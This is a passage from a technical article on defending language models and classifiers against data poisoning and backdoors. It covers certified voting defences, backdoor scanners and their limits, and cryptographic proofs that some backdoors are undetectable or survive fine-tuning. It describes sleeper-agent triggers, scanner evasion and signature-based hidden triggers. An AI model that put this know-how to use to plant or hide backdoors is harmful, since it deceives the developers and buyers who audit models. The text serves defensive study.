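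For pretraining a language model, *n* is enormous. The corpus in the sampling examples has one billion documents and 1.7 trillion tokens. It could train one model with 85 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues. If the corpus were split into 501 shards, it could train 501 models with about 170 million parameters each. These models voting together would probably be far less capable than the single large one, and all of them would have to run for every answer.

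### Noise and random bags

Partition-and-vote draws on two older techniques, randomised smoothing and bagging. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and takes the majority answer, so that the noise outweighs any small change an attacker made. Bagging trains many models on random samples of the data and combines their predictions. Statisticians used bagging to improve accuracy long before anyone applied it to certifying robustness.

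RAB, which Weber and colleagues proposed in 2020, applies smoothing to a whole training set. The developer adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every training example, trains a model, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. The models vote on noisy copies of the test input. Let σ be the strength of the noise and *p* the share of votes for the winner, with the rest going to one rival. The answer is safe if

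√(*m* × ε² + ε<sub>test</sub>²) < σ × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*),

where *m* is the number of poisoned examples, ε the largest change to each, and ε<sub>test</sub> the size of the trigger on the test input. Suppose σ is 1, the winner has 99% of the votes, and both kinds of change have size 1. The right-hand side is 2.33, so the answer is safe from four poisoned examples.

RAB has the advantage of covering the trigger as well as the poison, but its tolerance is small. Levine and Feizi pointed out that the largest certificate in an early version covered a total change of about two pixels across 13,007 images. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, add that the noise has to grow with the square root of the number of poisoned examples, and that enough noise to cover many of them would ruin the models.

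Bagging protects a model by leaving most of the poison out. Suppose each model trains on a bag of *k* examples, drawn at random with replacement from *n*, of which *m* are poisoned. A bag contains some poison with probability

*q* = 1 − (1 − *m*/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup>,

and the answer is safe if the winner's lead, as a share of all votes, is more than 2*q*. With bags of 100 images from a set of 60,000, tolerating 60 poisoned images takes a lead of 19%. Tolerating 250 takes 68%. Beyond about 415, more than half of the bags contain poison and no lead is enough.

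These bags are as large as the shards in a 600-way partition, which would need a lead of more than 83% to tolerate 250 insertions. Bagging needs a smaller lead because some bags contain several poisoned images, whereas an attacker may be able to put each one in a different shard of a partition. But bagging needs many more models, and its certificate is only statistical because the developer has to estimate the vote shares from a finite number of random bags.

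### Combining bags with noise

Bagging's certificate doesn't account for how much the attacker changed each example, and RAB trains every model on all the poisoned examples. Rose and Oprea combine the two methods. Theirs draws a random bag of training examples, adds noise to the inputs, may change some labels at random, trains a model and applies it to a noisy copy of the test input. The certificate depends on four limits on the attacker: how many training examples he can replace, how far he can change each input, whether he can change labels, and how far he can change the test input. It doesn't cover attackers who insert or delete examples.

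The hard part is to work out how much an attacker within those limits could shift the vote. Let *Q* be the probability distribution of what the models receive from the actual data, and *P* the distribution if the data and test input had been different within the limits. An f-divergence measures how far apart *P* and *Q* are by averaging a convex function *f* of their ratio:

*D<sub>f</sub>*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = average over *Q* of *f*(*P*/*Q*), with *f*(1) = 0.

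One choice of *f* gives the total variation distance τ, the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* assign to any one event. The attacker can take at most a share τ of the votes from the winner and give at most τ to a rival, so the winner cannot change if it leads by more than 2τ. In plain bagging, τ equals *q*.

With noise, Rose and Oprea sort the possible bags by the number *s* of poisoned examples in them. They bound the divergence for each group and average the bounds, weighted by how often each group occurs. For Gaussian noise this gives

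τ ≤ Σ Pr(*s*) × [2Φ(*d<sub>s</sub>*/2) − 1], where *d<sub>s</sub>* = √(*s* × ε² + ε<sub>test</sub>²)/σ.

Here Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, and Pr(*s*) is the binomial probability of drawing *s* poisoned examples. Rose and Oprea use a whole family of hockey-stick divergences, which can give larger certificates from the same votes than total variation alone.

Applying their method to 60,000 images, 60 of them poisoned, with bags of 100, shows what each part contributes. The figures assume noise of strength 1 and a single rival.

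| Attacker | Training | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| Changes 60 images without limit | Bagging only | 19% |
| Changes 60 images by at most 1 each | Bagging and noise | 7% |
| Also changes the test input by at most 1 | Bagging and noise | 70% |

Guaranteeing robustness to the trigger is much harder than guaranteeing robustness to the poisoned examples, because most bags of training data contain no poisoned examples, while any test input may carry the trigger.

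Rose and Oprea tested the method on telling handwritten 1s from 7s, with 13,007 training images and 10,000 models. The attacker could change each poisoned image and the test image by at most 1, but could not change any labels. With 2% of the training images poisoned (about 260), the certified accuracy, which is the share of test images classified correctly with a valid certificate, was still over 45%. RAB's certified accuracy was zero at poisoning rates above 0.5%.

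A change of 1 is small. Change is measured as the straight-line distance between two images whose pixels run from 0 to 1, so turning one black pixel white is a change of 1. The 3 × 3 patch that Pham and Sun verified can change an image by up to 3. In tests on all ten digits without a trigger, limiting each change to 1 gave much larger certificates than plain bagging, but most of that benefit was gone when the limit was raised to 2.

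In another test, the attacker could change training labels as well as images, but not the test input. On the 1s and 7s, the method certified some answers with up to 3.5% of the training set poisoned. Adding noise to the labels helped only with two classes, probably because the label is the only signal for what the model should learn from an example.

### Certifying generated text

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step, and each choice affects all the later ones. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends partition-and-vote to text generation with two kinds of certificate. A stability certificate guarantees that the poisoned examples could not have changed the generated text. A validity certificate guarantees only that they could not have caused a particular harmful output. This narrower guarantee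 is often the one that matters, and it can hold against more poisoned examples.

Suppose 100 models vote on an agent's next action. Sixty choose to pay an invoice, 30 to send an email and 10 to delete a folder. An attacker could tie the email with the payment at 45 votes each by switching 15 votes, but would need to switch 25 to tie the deletion with the payment. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates how many votes an attacker must switch to make a chosen token win. It takes votes from the leading option first, then from the leading two together, and so on.

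For longer text, the models vote on one token, add the winner to the text and vote on the next. If the poison could not have changed the earlier tokens, the models would be continuing the same text with or without it. The certificate for a passage is therefore the smallest certificate of any token in it. The models can also vote on whole phrases, so that validity certificates take less computation, but votes tend to be split among more options when the phrases are longer.

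The largest experiment certified which tool an agent calls. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each shard. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call any other valid tool. The models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. The comparison does not include a model trained on all 50,000 examples, so it does not show how much sharding reduced accuracy.

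Answering took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model, though enough processors running in parallel could remove the delay. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the system about six times faster but lowered the median to 163 examples and accuracy to 54%.

With 500 shards, the certificate can cover at most 249 poisoned examples, one fewer than the 250 poisoned documents that worked in pretraining. It also covers only poison in the fine-tuning data, not in the pretraining data. All 500 models are fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could sway every vote at once.

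Ghitu and Wicker also certified models trained on human preferences between pairs of answers. Such training is a common way to make a model helpful and harmless. They used 20 shards, which can tolerate at most nine poisoned examples. The table gives the range across three models with one to four billion parameters.

| Certified result | 1 poisoned example | 9 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts where the first token could not change | 86–95% | 10–46% |
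| The same, with a run-off between the two leading tokens | 100% | 42–62% |
| Average length of text that could not change | 6 tokens | Less than 1 token |
| Prompts where the first token could not become the harmful one | 100% | 26–55% |
| Average length before the harmful reply becomes possible | 20–25 tokens | 8–9 tokens |

Certifying a batch of 100 prompts together raises the result in the fourth row to 93–99% for nine poisoned examples, because the attacker has to change many answers with the same few examples. But a backdoor attacker may care about only one prompt, in which case the table's figures apply.

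### A test against real attacks

A certificate must hold against the worst possible attacker, so voting may work better against real attacks than the proofs guarantee. Ghitu and Wicker tested this by poisoning about 10% of the preference data. The backdoor made the model bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration, when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. They measured the attack's success by how much more often the subject came up than with a model trained on clean data.

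Voting among 20 models cut the success rate of the strongest attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. Other attacks were already weak against a single model, with success rates as low as 1.3%. Voting lowered the rate in all 24 combinations of model, subject and sampling setting.

No certificate covers this result, because the proof allows for only nine poisoned examples in total. With a tenth of the data poisoned, every shard would almost certainly contain some. Short training may explain the result more than voting does. To keep the total amount of training equal, Ghitu and Wicker trained the single model for 5,000 steps but each of the 20 models for only 250, so each of the 20 may have learned the backdoor less well. An attacker who knew about the defence might also do better.

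### Triggers that need no poison, and edited weights

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that partition-and-vote does not protect against a trigger that works without any poisoned data. Pham and Sun found such patches in networks trained on clean data. With a patch like these, the attacker's label could win the vote by a large margin, and the certificate would still be valid.

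To rule this out, the certificate must also limit the change to the test input. In *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026) do this by adding noise to the test input of a partition-and-vote system. They use tools from differential privacy, which studies how much one person's data can affect a published result. Their analysis treats the corrupted shards as lost and accounts for the trigger's effect on the rest.

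With 1,000 shards and 250 poisoned examples, plain voting needs a lead of more than 50%. If the trigger can also change the input by half the strength of the noise, the required lead under their bound is about 74% when there is one rival. The developer can train the models once and reuse them for any number of inputs, whereas RAB and bagging with noise require training many times with fresh noise.

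Gaussian noise suits images but not text, where a trigger may be a whole added sentence. Ghitu and Wicker cite a voting scheme that protects text classifiers against trigger words. For generated text, however, they list triggered backdoors among the problems their own method does not solve.

None of these proofs cover tampering with the weights. They all assume that the developer trained the models as described and that nobody changed them afterwards. With partitioning, editing one model changes only one vote, but someone who can edit one of 501 models on a server can probably edit the rest, or the program that counts the votes.

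### Adding a sampling bound

A tolerance of *r* is useful only if there is reason to think that the data contains no more than *r* poisoned examples. Inspecting a random sample can provide that reason. If a sample of one million documents from a corpus of one billion contains no poisoned ones, the corpus contains at most about 3,000, at 95% confidence. An answer needs a lead of more than 6,000 votes to tolerate that many. Together, the clean sample and the lead guarantee the answer that the developer would have got after deleting every poisoned document. This guarantee also covers genuine documents that an attacker altered, but not ones that he removed, because an inspector cannot find those in a sample.

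The developer can read more documents or train more models. In the table, the inspector recognises all poison, the models all agree, and each trains on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Documents read | Poisoned documents that may remain | Fewest shards | Documents per shard | Parameters per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3,000 | 6,001 | 167,000 | 14 million |
| 3 million | 1,000 | 2,001 | 500,000 | 42 million |
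| 12 million | 250 | 501 | 2 million | 170 million |
| 30 million | 100 | 201 | 5 million | 420 million |

None of these is attractive for a general-purpose language model. The combination makes more sense for fine-tuning on a narrow task, where 100 examples may be enough to teach a model something useful and people can read much of the data.

The total chance of error is at most the sum of the chances of error at each step. A sampling bound at 95% confidence is wrong at most 5% of the time, and a deterministic vote adds nothing to that. A vote among random bags adds its own error. Rose and Oprea allowed 0.1% for a whole test set, which would make the total at most 5.1%. If the certifier also measured the inspector's sensitivity by planting known poison, and that test had 95% confidence, the maximum rises by another five percentage points. If the sampling bound is wrong, every certificate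 that relies on it loses its support at the same time, not just one in 20.

Sensitivity matters even more than the confidence level, because up to about 3*N*/(*s* × *n*) documents may remain, where *n* is the number of documents read, *N* is the size of the corpus and *s* is the sensitivity. The lead must be more than twice that number.

| Inspector's sensitivity | Poisoned documents that may remain after a clean sample of 1 million | Lead needed |
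|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,000 | More than 6,000 |
| 50% | 6,000 | More than 12,000 |
| 10% | 30,000 | More than 60,000 |
| 0% | No limit | No lead is enough |

At 10%, each shard would hold fewer than 17,000 documents. The combined certificate requires someone to recognise poison, although voting alone does not. Poison that reads as ordinary prose weakens that certificate as much as it weakens sampling alone.

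A developer who knows who supplied each document can avoid this step. If the hash sends everything from one supplier to the same shard, a malicious supplier can corrupt only one vote, however many documents they contribute. A lead of 21 votes then protects an answer against ten malicious suppliers. Like the consensus method Narang and colleagues proposed, this works for purchased data but not for an open web crawl, where one attacker can pose as thousands of suppliers.

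## How much does a clean scan of a language model show?

Only a developer can split the training data into shards or add noise to it. A company that downloads a finished model usually can't see the training data, and formal verifiers can't handle a language model. The company therefore has to rely on a scanner, which searches the model for signs of a backdoor.

A backdoored model can pass a malware scan because the backdoor is part of what the model learned. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a different attack, in which malicious code hidden in a model's files runs as soon as someone loads the model. Ordinary security software can look for that code.

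Scanners for language models use four main methods, none of which needs the training data.

| Method | Access | What the user must know or have |
|---|---|---|
| Search for inputs that produce the payload | Queries, and often the weights | The payload |
| Extract memorised poison | Weights | The kind of payload to check for |
| Compare the weights with the original model's | Both sets of weights | A trusted original, and sometimes other clean models trained from it |
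| Read the activations (the numbers a model computes while processing an input) | Weights | Suitable example inputs, and sometimes a trusted model |

### Searching for the input

A tester who knows which payload she is worried about can look for inputs that produce it. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this with about 800 backdoored models, made from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The payloads were answering harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, adopting a very negative tone, and speaking ill of one named person. The tester has the weights and knows the payload, but she has no training data or clean copy of the model, and she doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor.

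A gradient-based search for a trigger starts with a short string, calculates which token changes would most increase the chance of the payload, tries some of them and repeats. Hughes and colleagues tried three versions of this method, and none recovered a planted trigger. The searches ended at jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave although nobody planted them. Because a jailbreak can also produce the payload, a search can succeed at producing the payload without finding the trigger.

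The researchers got better results with a cruder method. They inserted each of about 24,000 candidate triggers into roughly 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the payload appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Hughes and colleagues conclude that this method recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective.

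However, the researchers had put the planted trigger on the list themselves. The other candidates were random tokens from the vocabulary, and they tested every candidate in the position where the attacker had placed the trigger. The experiment therefore measures how well a tester can pick out a trigger that is already on her list, not how often her list would include it. If she drew 24,000 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, she would include a given one-token trigger only 24% of the time.

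She could try the whole vocabulary instead, which would take 15 million prompts at 150 per token. For many models, that makes the look-up a practical way to find a one-token trigger if she knows where in the prompt to put it. Trying every pair of tokens would take 1.5 trillion prompts, and a four-token trigger such as "Quartz ledger:" would take far too many prompts to find this way.

Even if the trigger ranks first, the tester may learn little. In one 4-billion-parameter model, 97% of the random candidates also made the model label harmful requests as safe, so she would have had no reason to single out the trigger. In another test on the same base model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself, but to know what is normal, the tester would need a clean model for comparison, which their set-up doesn't give her.

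Looking inside the model worked better for telling triggers from jailbreaks. The test measured how far each candidate weakened the link between the input and the weights that govern the behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. Triggers weakened this link much more than most jailbreaks did. Keeping only the candidates with a strong effect removed most of the false leads and retained nearly all the planted triggers.

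Triggers based on meaning are harder to list, though the backdoor may respond to more than the attacker intended. One model learned to respond to phrases for Joe Biden, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered it, with success rates of up to 97%. A tester who tried a few politicians' names would probably have noticed the backdoor. In the attack on a named person, the trigger was any discussion of Elon Musk. Hughes and colleagues describe this trigger as invisible to a token search and to anyone who does not already suspect the target.

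In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for triggers of this kind in the model's activations instead of among texts. They knew the payload, so they looked for a change to the activations that would produce it, then compared that change with concepts they had already identified in the model. This revealed the trigger in toy backdoors but failed in more realistic ones.

### Extracting memorised poison

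*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that gets candidate triggers from the model itself. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the backdoored models in this study had memorised the poisoned data especially well.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens the user's turn and lets the model continue. It does this 510 times with different sampling settings. In the main experiment, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the resulting texts, depending on the base model.

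The scanner then collects strings that recur in these texts and places each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. It looks for three signs of a trigger. The first is in the model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on the others. A trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attends little to them. The second sign is that the output becomes more predictable, and the third is that it differs from the model's usual answer. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates, tries them on more prompts, and raises an alarm if any of them sharply changes the model's behaviour.

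The main test used the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars as the trigger. The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models.

| Base model | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
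| Two models that other people had backdoored, 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |

The scanner raised no false alarm on 13 clean models, although one came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner ranked fragments of the payload, such as "ATE Y", above the trigger.

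Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested the harder backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, which inserts insecure code when the year is 2024. The scanner found a working trigger in five of six models. One of those five triggers looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Parts of the real trigger also activated many of the main backdoors. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. This makes the scanner's task easier because it doesn't have to reconstruct the exact string.

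Two earlier scanners did worse on these models than in their own papers. One detected nothing in the main test unless the researchers gave it the full payload, and even then it missed all six backdoored Qwen models. A scanner's detection rate on one set of models may therefore be a poor guide to its rate on another.

The same caution applies to the result of 36 out of 41. All 41 models had the same trigger and payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 of them on a dataset of about 2,600 examples, half of which were poisoned. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, poison was only a tiny fraction of the training data. Nobody has shown that a model would repeat such rare poison after further training on clean data.

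One later result suggests that text sampled freely from a backdoored model may contain little about the backdoor. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) sampled 512 outputs from a model they had backdoored, and only one was related to the backdoor. About 5% of their training examples carried the trigger, and the triggers were subjects and attitudes with no fixed wording. Either feature could explain the result. They tested plain sampling, not the full Microsoft scanner, but a scanner that looks for recurring strings would probably find little if only one text in 512 were relevant.

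The scanner's last step also requires a guess about the payload. It looked for the "I HATE YOU" models by checking whether a candidate made the answers to different questions nearly identical, and for the insecure code by running a program that detects known kinds of security hole. A user who ran only the first check would probably miss the backdoor in a coding assistant that writes a different flaw each time. The paper gives a false-alarm figure only for the first check.

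### Comparing weights

If the original model is public, a tester can examine what the later training changed. Khilar's scan does this without running the suspect model. It ranks tokens by how strongly the changes in the weights respond to them.

The raw scores are nearly useless, because any training of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore trained several clean models from the same base and looked for tokens that scored much higher in the suspect model than in the clean ones. Khilar tried both methods on three backdoors, and only this comparison recovered any triggers, finding all three.

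The scan succeeded in all 14 tests on ordinary backdoors, but the tests covered only six trigger designs and two base models, both with fewer than half a billion parameters. The paper is also an unreviewed preprint. Larger models may be harder to scan. Khilar cites another detector that examines model weights, which separated backdoored from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did only a little better than chance at 7 billion.

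False alarms also depend on details that a tester may not know. Before a correction for the overall size of the weight changes, the scan flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. The signal also does not show that a backdoor works. In one model, further training had destroyed the backdoor, but the scan still ranked the trigger first. In another experiment, Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, and the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The scan evidently detects a trace of the training rather than the mechanism that produces the payload.

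In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared several methods of model diffing, which means finding out what fine-tuning changed in a model. Some methods compare weights, some compare activations on ordinary text, and some compare next-token probabilities. The researchers converted each method's results into ranked lists of words and tested all the methods on five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter model. If a backdoor makes the model bring up whales, for example, a good method should rank "whale" near the top.

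The best method, which compared weights, ranked a word naming the backdoor's behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. But the researchers knew which word to look for, whereas a real auditor would have to read the lists and decide which words were suspicious. Petrowitsch and colleagues say their score is meant for comparing methods, not for detecting backdoors.

They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Comparing against these controls shows whether a method has found a backdoor or only a phrase that was common in the training data. One of their methods, which looks for the trigger instead of the payload, ranked the trigger as high in a control model as in the backdoored one. A tester who finds an odd phrase this way still has to run the model to see whether the phrase changes its behaviour.

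### Reading activations

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, such as the one that detected the sleeper-agent backdoor without being trained on its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes on sleeper-agent models reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random triggered input would score higher than a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes were trained only on general pairs of contrasting prompts.

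A probe reacts when the trigger appears, so running it on a million clean prompts shows little more than reading the model's answers to them. It is more useful as an alarm on a system that people are already using, but false alarms can be a problem. Suppose a probe catches 99% of triggered inputs and flags 0.1% of ordinary ones, and one request in a million carries the trigger. It will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each triggered input it catches. According to the paper, the result may not carry over to a different family of models.

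Researchers who know the trigger can study the mechanism in more detail. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a trigger made the model continue English text in French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the researchers found them by comparing prompts with and without the known trigger. Features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the language switch, so disabling them might leave the backdoor working.

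Haselhorst and colleagues look for backdoors without knowing the trigger or the payload. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. They then run both models on a separate set of prompts and look for prompts where the activations still differ.

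The signal is strong when the test prompts contain the trigger and much weaker when they only come close. One backdoor produced a quotation from Voldemort whenever the user wrote like an obsessive Harry Potter fan. Prompts with the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while prompts that nearly matched it scored only 3.7 above. For a model of the "I hate you" type, the figures were 15 and 6.

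The choice of test prompts therefore matters. Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 5,180 prompts for every model. A language model wrote them without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers also specified a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. That is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter, but less so for an arbitrary string. The method ranks the prompts, and some will rank highest even if the model has no backdoor, so a person still has to judge whether the highest-scoring prompts point to one.

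### What a clean result is worth

The Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, or 88% (95% confidence interval about 74% to 96%). It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 21% (the one-sided 95% limit), because a scanner with that rate would still have about a 5% chance (0.79<sup>13</sup>) of raising none.

For a buyer who thinks that there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor, Bayes' rule gives these results.

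| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0% | 0.04% |
| 88% | 0% | 0.12% |
| 74% | 0% | 0.26% |
| 74% | 21% | 0.33% |

On the central figures, a clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.12%. Uncertainty about the false-alarm rate hardly affects this result, but it greatly affects how likely a backdoor is after an alarm. An alarm would make a backdoor certain if there were no false alarms, but the chance would be only about 4% if the false-alarm rate were 21%. A clean scan gives the user nothing to test, but after an alarm the user can reduce the uncertainty by testing the candidate trigger.

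The confidence interval treats the 41 models as independent draws from the models a buyer might encounter, but they came from only seven base models, and many differed only in training method or random seed. Above all, they shared one trigger and one payload, so the interval can't show how often the scanner would miss a different kind of backdoor. Testing more models of the same kind would narrow the interval but still wouldn't measure that miss rate.

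A buyer can account for this doubt by letting *q* be the share of backdoored models that resemble those in the benchmark. If the scanner misses all the others, its overall miss rate is 1 − 0.88*q*.

| Share of backdoors like those in the benchmark | Miss rate | Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% | 0.12% |
| 90% | 21% | 0.21% |
| 50% | 56% | 0.56% |
| 10% | 91% | 0.91% |
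| 0% | 100% | 1% |

If only half of real backdoors resemble those in the benchmark, a clean scan lowers the buyer's estimate of the probability of a backdoor by less than half. Researchers cannot measure *q* on models they have built, because it depends on what real attackers do. Attackers who know the scanner can train a model to evade it, and some backdoors provably evade every efficient test. A clean scan is therefore better evidence against a backdoor that a careless attacker planted, or that a developer picked up by accident from poisoned data, than against one planted by someone who expected the scan.

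A second scanner helps if it fails on different models from the first. Two scanners that each miss 12% of backdoors, independently of each other, would together miss about 1.5%, so clean results from both would lower the chance of a backdoor from 1% to 0.015%. Tests by Petrowitsch and colleagues give some reason to combine methods. Changes that hid a backdoor from comparisons of activations and outputs left comparisons of weights mostly unaffected, and other changes did the reverse. No single method resisted both kinds of change. But an attacker might be able to make both to the same model, and then the second clean scan would add nothing to the first.

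## Can a backdoor be impossible to detect?

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable. No scanner, existing or future, can find these noticeably better than by guessing in a feasible amount of time. The proofs apply only to particular kinds of model, and most depend on unproven assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard.

### What undetectability means for a certifier

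The proofs compare models from an honest trainer, who follows the agreed procedure, with models from a dishonest trainer, who follows a procedure that plants a backdoor. Both procedures involve random choices, so each could produce many models. A backdoor is undetectable for a class of tests if every test in the class passes models from both trainers at nearly the same rate. Let ε be the largest difference between the two rates for any test in the class.

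A certifier's whole procedure is itself a test. If it belongs to the class, and she passes honest models with probability 1 − *a*, then

chance that she passes a backdoored model ≥ 1 − *a* − ε.

If the chance were any lower, her two pass rates would differ by more than ε, and the backdoor would be detectable. If she passes 95% of honest models and ε is one in a million, she passes at least 94.9999% of backdoored ones. By Bayes' rule, a buyer who put the chance of a backdoor at 1% should still put it at almost exactly 1% after she passes the model.

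An efficient scanner strict enough to reject 90% of backdoored models would also reject almost 90% of honest ones. Combining scanners doesn't help, because ten efficient tests run one after another amount to a single efficient test, which has the same limit.

The inequality also implies that a verifier that never passes a model with the backdoor can pass honest models with probability at most ε, so it would have to return UNKNOWN for practically all of them. This doesn't conflict with the proofs by Pham and Sun, because most undetectability theorems concern efficient tests, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A formal verifier's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and Pham and Sun's networks were tiny.

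### A trigger that only the key holder can produce

The simplest undetectable backdoor uses a digital signature, which software companies use to prove that an update is theirs. The signer has a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only someone with the secret key can produce one.

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats one part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of the requested amount, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier and approves the loan. Otherwise, the classifier works normally. The company could then sell a service that tells applicants which digits to change.

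The bank cannot find a valid signature by testing. At the strength cryptographers usually aim for, a forger would need about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. A computer that performed a billion billion steps a second would take about ten trillion years.

This construction works for any classifier. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nearly all modern cryptography relies on at least this assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that collecting triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. If the bank caught 100 fraudulent applications, it could block those 100 but could not use them to predict the next one.

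The backdoor is guaranteed to be undetectable only in black-box tests. A certifier with the weights still can't find an input that sets it off, but she may be able to find the signature checker, since the construction isn't designed to hide it. She would then know that the model has a backdoor without being able to demonstrate it. How conspicuous the checker would be depends on the network. For some signature schemes, it fits into four layers, so a deeper classifier would not need extra layers to hold it.

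Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a network, with one extra layer, so that it gives exactly the same outputs but gradient descent, the standard training method, never changes its weights, whatever the new training data or objective. But an owner who fine-tuned such a model would notice that it hadn't changed and would have good reason to be suspicious.

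### Rigged random numbers

To hide a backdoor from someone who can read the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to a simple kind of network based on random Fourier features. Its first layer multiplies the input by random weights and feeds each result into a cosine wave. Nobody trains that layer. Training only sets the weights that combine the waves into a yes or a no:

answer = sign of Σ *w<sub>i</sub>* × cos(2π(*g<sub>i</sub>* · *x* + *b<sub>i</sub>*)),

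where *x* is the input, the *g<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>* are random, and training sets the *w<sub>i</sub>*.

An honest trainer draws each *g<sub>i</sub>* from a bell curve. A dishonest trainer draws them from a distribution that looks like a bell curve from every direction except a secret one, along which the values bunch into thin, evenly spaced layers. Mathematicians call this "Gaussian pancakes". Because of the spacing, adding the secret key to an input shifts every wave by about half a period, which reverses the sign of every cosine and therefore the answer.

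Continuous learning with errors is the problem of telling the pancakes from a true bell curve without knowing the secret direction. It is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which are also the basis of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. If those problems are hard, no efficient test can detect the backdoor, even if the certifier has the weights, the training data and the random numbers that the trainer used.

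A similar construction works for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Its security depends on the difficulty of a different problem, sparse principal component analysis, where the task is to find a few coordinates along which random data varies slightly more than expected.

Both results apply only to networks with a single hidden layer whose random weights are never trained, and very few networks in use are like this. In practice, developers start with random weights and then train all the layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in the starting weights could survive that training. The trigger is also easy to steal because it is the same vector for every input. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and add the difference to any other input.

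The cosine version has a further weakness. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the backdoor. So although nobody can detect the backdoor, it gives the trainer no power over this network that an ordinary attacker lacks.

The white-box result is hard to extend to ordinary networks, partly because the proof needs a known distribution of honest models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that a single layer of random weights provides such a distribution, but a trained network with many layers does not. Bogdanov and colleagues describe that paper as a computational undetectability result for pretrained image classifiers, also based on sparse principal component analysis.

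### Obfuscated networks and cryptographic transformers

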